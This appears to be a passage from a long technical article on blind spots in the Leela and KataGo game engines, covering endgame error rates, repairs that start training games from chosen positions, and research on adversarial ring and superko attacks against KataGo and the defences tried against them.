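| Rook v rook | 2,429,734 | 7.3% | 0.25% | 0.01% | 0 |
| Pawn v pawn | 4,733,080 | 10.0% | 0.88% | 0.44% | 423 |
| Pawn v queen | 4,320,585 | 10.4% | 1.09% | 0.14% | 13 |
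| Pawn v rook | 5,514,997 | 11.7% | 1.10% | 0.24% | 196 |

Across these endings, training reduced the policy's error rate from about 10% to 0.23%. With 400 visits, the strong network made 714 mistakes in 20.6 million positions, about one in 29,000, and none in the three-piece endings. Even without search, it made fewer mistakes overall than the weak network did with 400 visits.

The remaining errors tended to be in unusual positions. Only 3.4% of the queen-against-rook positions were draws, and the strong policy got 2.0% of those wrong, compared with 0.15% of the wins. Haque and colleagues also sorted positions by the number of half-moves to checkmate, either for the winner or after the defender's losing move. The policy made more errors at distances with few positions. This fits the coverage explanation, but they counted positions in the tablebase, and the counts may differ in Leela's training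 games. With 400 visits, the search corrected every policy error at short distances, but not all of those at longer distances.

In a few positions, a small search chose a worse move than the policy alone. In one, the king move Kb5 wins and Kd6 only draws. The policy gave Kb5 a slightly higher probability than Kd6 (0.0728 to 0.0702), but the value was slightly higher after Kd6 (0.2834 to 0.2707). The search therefore chose Kd6 at first, then returned to Kb5 once it had evaluated more of the later positions. In another, the pawn move d4 wins and the king move Kb3 draws. The policy gave d4 the higher probability (0.356 to 0.348), but the value was higher after Kb3 (0.146 to 0.105). The search chose Kb3 at every budget up to 1,600 visits. At about 2,200 visits it had gone deep enough to confirm the win, and from 2,700 it played d4. In both positions the policy probabilities were so close that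 a small error in the value was enough to change the search's choice.

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared Lc0 0.29.0 with Stockfish 15.1 on endings with three to five pieces, using a 1% sample of the five-piece positions. It set both engines to a rating of 2850, the highest that Stockfish's rating limit allowed. Most of the tests used no search, which makes the comparison awkward because Stockfish's small network scores positions but does not produce a policy, as Lc0's does.

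Without search, Lc0 spoiled 1.32% of wins and 1.07% of draws, and Stockfish spoiled 1.47% and 1.67%. The averages hide differences between types of ending:

- With three pieces, Stockfish made fewer mistakes.
- With four pieces, Lc0 made fewer mistakes in all seven groups of drawn positions and in four of the seven groups of wins.
- With five pieces, Stockfish did better in most groups. The main exception was bishop and knight against a pawn, where it spoiled 7.5% of the draws and Lc0 spoiled 3.6%.

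Lc0 rarely made mistakes when it could attack the opponent's last pawn. In winning positions with a rook against a pawn, the pawn was under attack in only 3.4% of Lc0's mistakes, compared with 28.8% of its correct answers.

Sadmine and colleagues then gave both engines 400 nodes in four sets of positions where their results had differed most. Both made far fewer mistakes, and the gap narrowed, though Lc0 stayed ahead. These endings have too few pieces to test most fortresses, but the results don't support the idea that Lc0 is generally bad at recognising or holding draws.

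### Corrected results and predicted game length

The Leela project uses tablebases to correct its training data. According to the guide *lc0 colab notebooks*, a tool called the rescorer checks whether a training game reaches a tablebase position and, if it does, rewrites the game according to perfect play from there. If a defender reaches a drawn ending but loses after a random training move, the original record would label the defender's earlier positions as losses. The rescorer can correct those labels because the tablebase shows that the ending was drawn. Such cases may not be rare, because Leela Chess Zero's *Joking FTW, Seriously* (2021) says that the move played in training games very often differs from the best move found.

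This can help with small fortresses. The Penrose set includes a 1953 study by P. Pechenkin in which two knights and a pawn hold a draw against a queen and a pawn. Including the kings, the position has seven pieces, the most that complete tablebases cover. Penrose's own position has 17, so ten would have to be captured before a tablebase could give the answer. The fortress holds because Black cannot force any captures.

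Another addition, in version 0.25, predicts how many moves remain. It addresses won games that Lc0 fails to finish, which users had already complained about in 2018. In the forum thread *Endgame analysis*, a user advised against the T60 networks, saying that they could throw away a win when many moves were winning. A reply suggested that the new feature might help once networks had trained with it.

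In the release notes, *lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020), the Leela team hoped that the search would use this prediction to choose shorter wins. They also hoped that using it in training games would teach networks to avoid aimless moves even when the search did not use the prediction. The notes give no measurements of either effect.

Predicting that many moves remain does not distinguish a slow win from a fortress, since both make for long games. Haque and colleagues describe a more useful output in newer Lc0 networks, which predict the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss separately. A single value of 0 can mean either a certain draw or equal chances of winning and losing. The three probabilities can distinguish these cases, though the network still has to learn from its games which positions are fortresses.

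## Repairing blind spots with chosen starting positions

Self-play corrects an error only if its games reach the positions where the error matters, so the most direct repair is to start some games from those positions. David Wu has used this method on KataGo since 2019, for targets ranging from one famous Go problem to every large ring of stones.

### From a user's report to a training game

The process begins when someone notices an error. In June 2021 Wu, posting as lightvector in *KataGo 1.9.0 released!*, asked users to send him corner openings that KataGo misjudged. Users could send these as SGF files, the usual text format for Go games, which can store variations as well as the moves played. According to a user in the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, most of the positions Wu adds come from professional games where the human player found a better move than KataGo's analysis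 did.

The move KataGo most needs to learn sometimes comes later in the line than the one it first overlooks. Wu posted an illustrated example with a second blind spot deeper in the same line. Someone reporting a blind spot can look for such a move by playing out the line and checking where KataGo's evaluation finally changes. The report is more useful if it also includes the later positions, because games that start from the first one may never reach them.

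The rest of the process is close to ordinary self-play:

1. Wu adds the file to a pool of positions. In 2021 he did this about once a month.
2. Most training games still begin in the usual way, but a small share begin from a position in the pool.
3. The current network plays both sides from there, and the program trains on the game like any other.

Suppose the pool contains the position after a strong move that KataGo normally ignores. The player who made the move wins most of the games that start there, so the network learns to value the position correctly. When a later search starts one turn earlier and tries the move, the network rates the resulting position well, so the search favours the move. Training then raises the move's probability.

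That last step works only if the search tries the move. KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets*, the release note for a set of networks from 2020, describes hint positions, which address this problem. Each pairs a starting position with an unexpected move that may be good. The program uses noise to promote that move, which ensures that the search examines it more deeply than it otherwise would.

In the earlier example of a refutation with a prior of 0.0003, a hint that raised the prior to 0.1 would make the search first try the move after 14 visits instead of about 200,000. That may be enough if the network already evaluates the resulting position correctly. If it doesn't, the search will abandon the move again until games from further along the line have corrected the evaluation.

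In both methods, a human chooses where the game starts and, for a hint, which move the search must examine. The training program records only which moves KataGo's own search preferred and who won the game, so the network does not copy a human answer. If the suggested move is bad, the search gives it few visits, and the network does not learn to play it. Wu wrote that KataGo learns a reported move only if it "agrees" that the move is good after playing it out.

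Users cannot easily get the same effect by changing the engine's settings. KataGo 1.9.0 let them discourage particular opening patterns with a penalty. A user called emerus tried a negative penalty, which acts as a bonus, to make KataGo analyse some moves it overlooked, but it seemed to have no effect. As lightvector explained, the bonus counts only after the search has visited the move, and the network cannot predict it, so adding the bonus in effect created a new blind spot.

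Starting from existing positions can also introduce errors. KataGo's *Various bugfixes for search and training* lists a bug in training games that started from existing positions. If White had moved first, the program reversed komi, the points that compensate White for moving second. With a komi of 7.5, this would have shifted the score by 15 points, enough to make a balanced position hopeless for one side.

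### One problem for a week

The Japanese master Inoue Dosetsu Inseki compiled the problem collection *Igo Hatsuyoron* in 1713. Its problem 120, which involves an enormous capturing race, is often described as the hardest Go problem ever composed. An early choice can affect the result a hundred moves later, and analysts had not settled the correct line despite many years of combined work. As far as Jane Street knew, every earlier engine had failed on it almost completely, including KataGo's June 2019 network.

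Wu trained that network, which was about as strong as ELF OpenGo, for another week on 28 GPUs. About 70% of the self-play games started from the problem. The other 30% were ordinary games, to keep the network effective on other positions. Wu had begun with an even split, but problem games are shorter because the board is already partly full, so they supplied less than half of the training positions.

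Only about a sixth of the problem games began from the original diagram. The others started from positions in the variations of earlier human solutions, or in lines that KataGo had preferred during the first few days. Wu chose these positions because he wanted KataGo to be able to analyse the human solutions and was not sure it could learn the problem from the diagram alone. He did not tell it how humans had judged any of them.

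Wu also had to avoid choosing too many positions from the end of the game. If every position in a tree of variations has two continuations, about half of all the positions are on the last move, where almost nothing remains to decide. He therefore made each later position less likely to be chosen, in proportion to the number of positions at that stage, so that each stage of the game came up about equally often.

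Solving the problem requires finding the best possible score, but KataGo is trained mainly to win. Wu therefore set the komi in each starting position to KataGo's current estimate of fair komi, plus or minus a small random amount, typically about a point. This made the game so close that losing a single point could change the winner.

During the week, KataGo kept rediscovering known human variations and changing its preference between them. Only in the last few days did it find the "guzumi", one of the strangest moves in the human solution. By the end, KataGo's evaluations changed with differences of a single liberty in the main fights. It confirmed most of the surprising tactics people had found and proposed three new moves in the main line. The best known human line had Black winning by 3 points, but KataGo's version had White winning by 2, or at least by 1. The margin was uncertain partly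 because KataGo did not yet support Japanese scoring, which can differ by a point from the rules it used.

The network still made mistakes. In a few lines, its estimates differed greatly from the values it reached once the moves were played out, and in some it needed tens of thousands of visits to settle on what seemed to be the right move. Jane Street described the experiment as informal. Wu did not repeat the run or compare it with one that used only the original diagram, and he also changed how the training program selected data, so it is unclear how much each choice contributed.

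### What human analysts found later

*Variations of Our Solution (IIIb)* (2021) continued the study of Igo Hatsuyôron 120 with KataGo and found several more errors. The 2019 network had evaluated the guzumi as a move Black could delay, but the analysts concluded that Black has to play it before a particular exchange on the left side. Joachim Meinhardt, one of the analysts, also found a way to lead KataGo into a triple ko, in which three kos let the players repeat the position forever, so the game ends without a result.

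In December 2020, the contributor Friday9i supplied a network trained further on the problem. The network usually played the guzumi early, but if Black delayed the move, it still fell for the triple ko. Friday9i's later training therefore focused more on that position, and the July 2021 version handled the fight better.

A more revealing error appeared in June 2021. After one move in the upper left corner, the players could make the next exchanges in a different order. KataGo had trained very little on this order because the original one was better for White. About half the games in one self-play series from the new variation contained mistakes, and more search did not reliably reduce the number of mistakes. The analysts had to find the errors by hand, much as they had before KataGo could help.

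Friday9i added these games to the training material. By the end of July the network played "incomparably better", according to Igo Hatsuyôron 120, but it still made errors. So even training devoted mainly to a single problem left gaps in variations the network had rarely played out. These corrections did not change the main result, a two-point win for White.

KataGo's *Extra Networks* page also offers a larger, 40-block network for the same problem. Friday9i trained it for close to a year and released it in February 2022. The page credits the special networks and the human analysis with major advances in understanding the problem.

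### Mi Yuting's flying dagger

The flying dagger is a joseki, an established series of moves in a corner, named after the Chinese professional Mi Yuting. People play it in real games, whereas Problem 120 would hardly ever arise in one. The sequence begins when a player invades at the 3-3 point, three lines from each edge. Wu, writing as lightvector in *Flying dagger tesujis*, thought it might be even more complex than the taisha and the avalanche, two older joseki known for their many variations.

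His thread collects some of the joseki's more surprising tactics and traps, which he explored with an engine specially trained on it. Engines without such training find some of these lines very difficult and have outright blind spots in others. Although the joseki starts in an empty corner, self-play may rarely reach its hardest lines, because both copies choose something simpler if the network slightly underrates an early move. Wu warned that he could not guarantee the analysis because it was his interpretation of the engine's output.

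The experimental networks of 2020 were meant to handle the flying dagger joseki much better. Between 5% and 10% of their training data came from games with external starting positions or hints, including positions from human games. These games covered more than the flying dagger, so the percentage does not show how many were needed for that joseki.

According to KataGo's release note, the new networks were not necessarily stronger than the last ones trained without external positions. Some might be slightly weaker in matches between KataGo networks, possibly because some of their training had gone to shapes that seldom occur in such games. Wu hoped they would do better against other opponents, but said this had yet to be tested.

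Such matches are a poor measure of this repair because both networks may avoid the flying dagger. But a player who studies the joseki with KataGo benefits every time, because the older network would recommend bad moves. The release also included intermediate networks so that users could see how each new batch of external positions changed the policy and evaluation.

According to a post in *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, all networks with fewer than 20 blocks predate blind-spot training, and they can be very bad at the flying dagger and the sharper lines of some other openings. Another user in the thread had relied on a 15-block network since February 2020 without encountering any of these failures, so whether an old network is good enough depends on what its user plays.

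According to the thread, Wu had also trained KataGo on broken ladders from professional games. One user said it then read them noticeably better without getting worse at normal ladders. According to another post, even the large networks may still have some trouble with the rare failing ladders that are worth running.

### Eight games in ten thousand

Wu could not find enough large rings in professional games to train KataGo on them. Wang and colleagues gave him the game records from the adversary they had built, which contained many. In an Ars Technica article about Go, Wu said it had become much easier to generate many "semi-random examples".

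In mid-December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's public training run so that 0.08% of its games started from positions where a ring was already under attack. According to Wang and colleagues, the aim was to improve KataGo's understanding of rings without weakening its normal play. Wu put the share at "a few tenths of a percent" in an early 2023 comment on *Go has been un-solved*. He may have raised it by then, or one of the figures may be imprecise.

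If every ring in the training data died, the network could learn to treat all rings as lost. When games start in the middle of the attack, the defender may still save the ring, so the network has to learn which rings are in danger.

KataGo's public run has averaged about 350,000 games a week since 2020, according to its published totals, so 0.08% would be about 280 games a week, or roughly 6,000 by mid-May 2023. That is a small share, but by Wu's estimate large rings in doubt occur in fewer than one natural game in a thousand, so it would have roughly doubled the number of games containing them. The new games also began with an attack, whereas many rings in natural games are never seriously threatened.

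The improvement came in stages. Wu compared two successive 60-block networks, about 21 and 22 networks after the change, on a position where White could kill a ring with a large eye attached. The search found the killing move after about 5,000 visits with the earlier network and about 500 with the later one. Both networks evaluated the move correctly within a few visits to it, so nearly all of the delay came before the search first tried it.

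Wu explained that KataGo first had to learn the moves that follow. White has to fill the ring's liberties, let Black capture three stones, play back into the middle of the space they leave, and then continue filling. Until the network evaluated the ring as killable at each of these steps, the first move looked useless and training did not push the policy towards it. With much older networks, a search might need many visits before trying a neglected move at each of several steps in a row, and even 10 million visits might not be enough.

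By May 2023, the original adversary rarely beat a newer network, b60c320-s7701878528. It had won all 1,048 games against Latest (b40c256-s11840935168) without search and with the pass rule. Against the newer network, also without search, it won 118 of 2,000 games, or 5.9%, according to the project's page *Early adversarial training*. When the newer network used 32 visits, the adversary won none of 50 games.

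The two networks differ in more than their training on rings. The newer one has 60 blocks instead of 40. The adversary had trained to exploit Latest, and it also did poorly against the much weaker cp39. The adversary's win rate fell steadily across successive 60-block networks after Wu introduced the new positions, which is stronger evidence that the positions helped. The page also reports that the May 2023 network is better at defending the ring, so it did not win simply by avoiding such groups. The result applies only to this adversary, which won again after further training.

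People benefit from a repaired network only after they install it. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a thread about Pelrine's wins on the KGS server, a user guessed that the KataGo bots there were still running older networks. Wu replied that the latest 60-block network had already improved a lot on these positions.

### Why the repairs needed such different shares

The table compares the three cases.

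| | Problem 120 (2019) | Flying dagger (2020) | Rings (from December 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of games from chosen positions | About 70% | 5–10%, including other external positions | About 0.08% |
| Target | One position and its variations | One corner opening with many lines | Large rings anywhere on the board |
| Reported gain | Understood most of the main fights and found three new moves | Expected to understand the opening much better | Original adversary's wins without search fell from 100% to 5.9% |
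| Cost | A week on 28 GPUs | Possibly slightly weaker against other KataGo networks | A tiny share of ordinary training |

The broadest target received the smallest share of games. This makes sense if the network's trouble with rings comes largely from one faulty method of judging them, because examples with different shapes can then all help to correct it. Problem 120, by contrast, consists of many separate tactical facts, and learning one does not necessarily help with the next, as the changed move order showed. The flying dagger is probably closer to Problem 120 in this respect, though its positions recur in many games.

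The ring positions also had more time to take effect. The problem network trained for one week, while the ring positions stayed in the public run for five months before the May 2023 network appeared. Even a small share of a run that large can supply a useful number of examples. For problem 120, Wu and the analysts wanted the exact score under best play, so a one-point mistake counted as an error. The test for rings was whether KataGo could beat one particular opponent, and it could pass that test while still misjudging many positions.

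If a developer uses only special positions, the network can lose its other skills. KataGo's extra networks include one from October 2023 that trained only on 9-by-9 boards, including large trees of positions that the main networks had badly misjudged. After a few months on a couple of GPUs, it was probably one of the strongest KataGo networks at that size. But according to KataGo's page, it will have lost the ability to evaluate other board sizes. The ordinary games in Wu's mixtures guard against this but slow learning on the target.

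### Reporting errors in 2025 and 2026

KataGo's developers still make these repairs. In April 2025 they published FD3, a network that a contributor had fine-tuned privately, and noted that it might lack some of that year's ongoing fixes for blind spots and other misjudgements. A user who chooses such a network for its strength in normal games may give up some recent repairs.

The tools have also remained in use. The version 1.16.0 release notes (KataGo, 2025) list small updates to the programs that process SGF files and hints, and better handling of games from GoGoD (a large collection of professional games) and Fox (an online Go server) when producing training data. The developers can therefore draw on large collections of existing games as well as individual reports.

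Many reports now go through the Computer Go Discord, a chat server. In a 2026 interview with Lantz, the Go teacher Nate Morse said its members are excited to receive positions where KataGo makes a real error, because they like to train it on such positions. He said the examples usually involve very complicated questions of whether a group lives or dies. In 2021, Wu had asked for corner openings, which are easier to recognise and collect.

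In one week in autumn 2026, 62 volunteers contributed about 408,000 training games to KataGo's public run. If 0.08% of those games had started from a particular family of positions, that would have been about 330 games. The run began switching its self-play to transformer networks in August 2026, but the stored positions remain usable because any network can play from them and produce new training data.

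People still need to report errors because ordinary training may leave one in place for months, as it did with the misread ladder that sunshower posted. Reporting an error does not guarantee that it will be fixed.

Someone also has to recognise the error, which is hard when the engine is much stronger than its users. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, one user suggested that training should automatically create a new adversary each time KataGo learns to resist the last one. Another thought this might be the best solution but expected it to be very expensive.

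## How the repairs fared against new attacks

By May 2023, training KataGo on ring positions had nearly stopped the adversary that exposed its trouble with them. But that adversary was fixed and still played the strategy it had learned against an older network. Anyone who wants to beat the repaired network can train a new adversary against it. KataGo's repairs have mostly stopped the attacks that prompted them but not attacks trained after the repair.

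### The 2023 retest

Wang and colleagues continued training their original adversary against repaired networks, the last of which was b60c320-s7701878528 from May 2023. After another 1,154.9 GPU-days, the adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 (17.5%) at 100,000. With so few games, the last figure is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 33%. The adversary still won by capturing a ring, but now built it in the middle of one side instead of in a corner.

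David Wu had already written in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that the repaired 60-block network had improved mainly in positions a few moves before the capture. He thought a player could still exploit the network by making the loss of the ring inevitable much earlier.

The extra training lowered the adversary's win rate against its old target, the pre-repair network Latest, from 97.3% to 55.8%. The retrained adversary won 12.75% of 400 games against an 18-block KataGo network it had never trained on, so the new version of the attack was not specific to one network.

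The attack now required more computing. Including its original training, the adversary had used 50% more computing than before, yet it won fewer than half of its games at 4,096 visits, down from nearly all of them. Its win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped to meet a conference deadline, and they estimated very roughly that reaching 90% would take about 10,000 GPU-days. They thought that much more training on rings might mean that exploiting KataGo would take too much computing to be practical.

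### New rings against KataGo's chosen positions

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, beginning with KataGo's own method of starting some self-play games from ring positions. They wanted a defended engine to make no game-losing mistakes that an ordinary player would avoid, and they wanted any reliable attack on it to take a lot of compute to train.

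The new attacks targeted two 18-block KataGo networks, from December 2023 and May 2024. In training that included ring positions, these networks had used 3.3 and 4.7 times as much data as the May 2023 network.

To attack the December network, the researchers gave the retrained adversary from 2023 another 1,098 GPU-days of training, updating its opponent as KataGo released new networks. The adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Its rings nearly always enclosed the same shape, which contains two cuts. The researchers suspect that KataGo's training against rings had left it with fewer weaknesses, so the adversary had to rely on a narrow one.

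Another adversary beat the same network in 91% of games at 512 visits without using rings. It got KataGo to give away two stones at the wrong moment.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. The researchers then trained a third adversary against the May 2024 network, again starting from the 2023 adversary. The new adversary built larger, oblong rings. The table gives the attackers' win rates.

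| Attack | KataGo's visits per move | December 2023 network | May 2024 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% | 0% |
| Ring around a double cut | 4,096 | 65% | 3% |
| Large ring | 65,536 | 35% | 56% |

The repair worked very well against the two attacks it targeted, and it worked faster than the first ring positions, which took several hundred million training steps to sharply reduce the original adversary's win rate. But the May network lost 75% of its games to the large-ring adversary at 4,096 visits, and it still lost most of them at 65,536.

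The large-ring adversary needed only 293 further GPU-days, about a quarter of what the double-cut adversary had used, so the compute needed for a new attack did not keep rising as KataGo trained on more rings. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers had improved their training settings in the meantime. They also guess that the double-cut adversary learned slowly because it faced a long series of opponents and happened to settle on an attack that was hard to improve. Including the earlier training it built on, the large-ring adversary used 3,671 GPU-days, about 9% of what KataGo's developers and volunteers had used for the May network.

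The large-ring adversary also won 35% of its games against the December network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the double-cut adversary, although only the double-cut adversary had trained against that network. The December network therefore already had this weakness, and the double-cut adversary had not learned to exploit it.

Kellin Pelrine learned both ring attacks and used them against the December network without computer help. The double-cut attack took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. In the game he won, his last threat against the ring also threatened to capture a valuable group of stones attached to it. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, suggests that this made the move look natural and kept KataGo from searching for the danger to the ring. The large-ring attack was easier, and he won with it on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

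### A gift of two stones

The adversary that uses the gift attack started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to build rings. The researchers chose this starting point to encourage it to find a different attack.

The attack depends on positional superko, a broader form of the rule against immediate recapture in a ko. It forbids any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of stones on the whole board. The simplified diagram below shows a corner, with X for Black and O for White. KataGo is White and moves next.

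```
3  X X O . .
2  X X O O .
1  . O . O .
   A B C D E
```

The black stones belong to a larger group with one eye elsewhere, so Black needs a second eye here to live. White can prevent it by playing C1, which connects the stone on B1 to the others. White could even play elsewhere, because if Black then took A1, White could still connect at C1. In the gift attack, White instead adds a second stone:

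1. White plays A1. The two stones on A1 and B1 now have one liberty, at C1.
2. Black plays C1 and captures both.
3. Black's stone on C1 has only one liberty, at B1. White would like to capture it by playing there, but that would restore the board from before step 1, so the rule forbids it.
4. White has to play elsewhere. Black plays B1, which makes an eye at A1, and the dead group comes back to life.

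White can capture at B1 only after making a threat elsewhere that Black has to answer, because those two moves change the board and make the capture legal. An attacker therefore has to leave White with few threats. But even without the rule, White would have gained nothing from the gift, since recapturing would only have restored the original position with Black to move.

In one game from the project's website, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It began offering pairs of stones at move 206, when this was still harmless. At move 344, another gift revived a large black group. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but it made the same mistake on the other side of the board at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

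KataGo trains under superko rules, and one of its inputs marks every move that those rules currently forbid. But like the inputs for ladders and liberties, this one describes only the current board. It does not mark B1 when White is deciding whether to play A1, because the capture is not yet illegal.

Wu offered an explanation for the gift attack in the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the research. The choice between versions of the superko rule almost never affects the best move. Shapes like the one in the attack are fairly common in real games, but the moves usually come in a different order and the gift does no harm. Wu found that changing the rule made no difference to the network's predictions before search in these positions. His best guess is that the network learned from the many harmless cases and overgeneralised to the rare one where the rule decides the game.

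This error is only two or three moves deep, so Wu expected search to correct it more easily than errors about rings. Consistent with this, the adversary's win rate falls sharply once KataGo has more than about 1,024 visits. Pelrine reproduced the attack against KataGo without search, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo no longer offered the stones, even when he set up the right shapes. The attack works only in a narrow range of conditions, because KataGo must rate the gift highly enough to play it without searching far enough to find Black's second eye.

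The adversary won no games against Latest, even when Latest had only 4 visits. Wu found that older networks misjudged the gift positions too, which suggests that KataGo did not acquire the flaw during its later training. The adversary probably failed because it had learned how to steer the December 2023 network into those positions, and older networks play differently in the moves leading up to them.

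### Nine rounds of attack and defence

As their next defence, Tseng and colleagues kept training new adversaries as the network learned to resist the old ones. They started with Latest and the original ring adversary, and each round had two steps:

1. They trained the network until it stopped improving against the current adversary. The adversary played in 18% of the games, and the rest were ordinary self-play, to preserve the network's general strength.
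2. They then trained the adversary against the improved network.

After nine defence steps, the final network lost only a small percentage of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. The training also made it about 107 Elo points weaker than Latest at 4,096 visits, but it was still far above human level.

Across all nine rounds, the attacks took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 GPU-days the defence took. The researchers could therefore produce only a few attacks for the network to learn from, and the adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly once the network had 16 or more visits.

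The researchers then tested the final network against three attacks it had not been trained against. They produced one by further training the latest adversary in the series. The other two started from earlier adversaries and had no access to the networks from the intermediate rounds. A dash in the table means the researchers gave no figure.

| Attack on the final network | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
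|---|---|---|---|
| "Atari" adversary | 81% | 4% | – |
| "Stalling" adversary | 91% | 5% | – |
| Next adversary in the series | – | 59% | 42% |

The atari adversary is named for the many stones it leaves for KataGo to capture. It encourages KataGo to build a long ring containing bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap one point wide. A bamboo joint is normally a strong connection because if the opponent plays one of the two points in the gap, the owner can play the other.

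At the end, the adversary threatens to split a joint. KataGo connects, which uses up a liberty, and loses the whole ring on the next turn. It could have saved the ring by capturing some of the stones in atari instead. The original adversary exploited similar liberty shortages before it learned to build rings, and the atari adversary started its training from that stage.

The stalling adversary passes for its first few moves. The reason this helps is uncertain, but *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, suggests that it might put KataGo in unfamiliar positions or help the adversary set up long groups near the edge. When the adversary plays Black, this strategy also relies on a default setting that stops KataGo from passing in reply and winning at once.

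The next adversary in the series won most of its games against the final network at 4,096 visits, so the network still had serious weaknesses that these two adversaries had not found. Both had stopped improving by the end of their training, and the network seems much safer at that setting when judged only by their results.

A failed attack is weak evidence that a network is safe. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against search. Tseng and colleagues suspect that an adversary's starting point matters, because one that already beats a searching opponent may keep to strategies that work against search. The stalling adversary is an exception, since it started from such an adversary and still failed at high visit counts.

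The successful adversary also won 36% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, without training against it. The two networks were trained on different ring positions but still shared a weakness.

All three new attacks used far less computing power than the defended network, whose total includes both sides' training in the earlier rounds. The atari adversary used about 5% as much, and the next adversary in the series used about 26%. An amateur could also have avoided the network's losing mistakes nearly every time, so the network met neither of the researchers' standards.

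### A transformer trained from scratch

For the last defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a transformer and trained the new network by self-play. Without further training, the original ring adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After 409 more GPU-days of training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits, a setting at which they estimate the transformer is slightly better than the best humans. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a ring at that setting, and found this the easiest of the attacks he reproduced.

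Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution does not cause the weakness, but the network's design may still affect how serious it is. For comparison, they trained a small convolutional network in the same way, and it became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than the transformer did. They also cite a network combining both designs that handled a set of ring positions better than a similar convolutional network, though it still made mistakes.

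The convolutional network also lost heavily to the adversary trained against the transformer, so the fault that adversary exploited was not unique to transformers. In both networks, the vulnerability appeared early in training and increased as further self-play made them stronger.

The transformer has only 16 layers, which might be too few to analyse a large ring, so the researchers tested it with a ring on an 11-by-11 board, where everything is closer together. Black is winning in this position, but with 512 visits the transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9% on average over ten trials. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which is about right. Lack of depth is therefore an unlikely explanation for the error, although the researchers do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. At 2,048 visits, the search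 corrected most of the error on the unbroken ring.

These results still fit the other half of Wu's explanation in *Go has been un-solved*, the shortage of examples.

### The flying dagger returns

The transformer also happens to test another repair, KataGo's practice of starting about 14% of its self-play games from chosen positions. These include lines of the flying dagger, a complicated corner opening that early versions of KataGo misplayed. Tseng and colleagues did not have these positions, so they trained the transformer without them.

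To check the transformer's strength, the researchers paid two professionals to play against it at 65,536 visits. It beat Yilun Yang, ranked 7 dan. Ryan Li, ranked 4 dan, then opened with the flying dagger. According to KataGo's analysis in *Vision transformer*, the transformer made several small errors and then a larger one at move 34, when it should have captured a single stone. It never caught up. Li agreed to avoid the opening in a second game, and the transformer won by four points.

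So an engine trained without the flying dagger positions had the same trouble as KataGo before its repair. This supports the view that KataGo improved because of those positions, and that engines do not easily learn the same things from ordinary self-play. However, the evidence comes from only one game, and the transformer had far less training, with 563 GPU-days compared with more than 33,000 for KataGo's December 2023 network. It might have learned the opening with more training.

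The flying dagger repair seems to have lasted better than the repair of rings, but its test was much easier. Tseng and colleagues trained adversaries to win by any means, and none of the adversaries they describe used the flying dagger. An adversary limited to that opening might still find lines that KataGo misplays.

### How many kinds of ring fight there are

In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a reader called gwern asked whether the attacks were fundamentally the same, and whether some of them pushed the disaster too far ahead for the network to detect. Wu replied that the atari attack and the attack on the transformer were both still ring attacks. He thought it mattered little which variation a particular adversary had converged on.

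Wu argues that there are a huge number of kinds of ring fight. A ring can be large or small, solid or loosely connected. It may have no eye, a small eye or a big one, and eyes of four or more points behave differently in a capturing race. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided, and there may be another ring inside. The ring may also be racing against a group outside it, and some liberties may depend on kos or need preparatory moves. Ten independent yes-or-no features would give 1,024 combinations, before counting liberties or the positions of the stones.

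Ordinary races between large groups vary just as much, and some are hard even for professionals after a lifetime of study. Self-play explores these races fairly well because they come up often. Rings are rare, and Wu thinks that what the network learns from ordinary races does not carry over to them well enough. The network is therefore left with many separate mistakes. An adversary finds one or two of them more or less by chance, and once it is winning, its training does little to push it toward others.

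The changes in the adversary's tactics over the nine rounds fit this account. KataGo learned to beat each version and then lost to the next. The adversary first enclosed a small living group, then a very large one. In the middle rounds it claimed territory and let KataGo come in and close the ring. Later it built kos into the inner group, and the adversary that beat the final network used a diamond of four stones.

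Tseng and colleagues point out that a person who knows how to beat one of the ring attacks can almost certainly beat them all. In the games they show, KataGo could have captured the weak group inside the ring before losing the ring. Wu's point about variety therefore explains why a network that learns ring fights piecemeal keeps losing to new versions of the attack, but not why it fails to learn the simple rule that people use.

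More examples might eventually teach the network that rule. The known attacks failed quickly once Wu added positions from them to its training, so it can apply what it learns from examples to games that do not repeat them exactly. But after nearly a year and a half of training with ring positions, what it had learned did not extend to a larger ring.

### The latest test

The May 2024 network appears to be the most recent KataGo network publicly tested against a retrained adversary. KataGo released larger and stronger 28-block networks that same month, but Tseng and colleagues would have had to update their modified version of KataGo to run them. Pelrine's July 2024 win with the large ring was against the older December 2023 network.

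KataGo has since moved to transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the online Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights since the service adopted the strongest of the new networks, but it gives no figures and does not mention rings. The 2024 transformer's losses do not reliably indicate how the new networks would do, because that transformer was much weaker and never trained on KataGo's ring positions. Training a new adversary against one of the current networks would test this directly.
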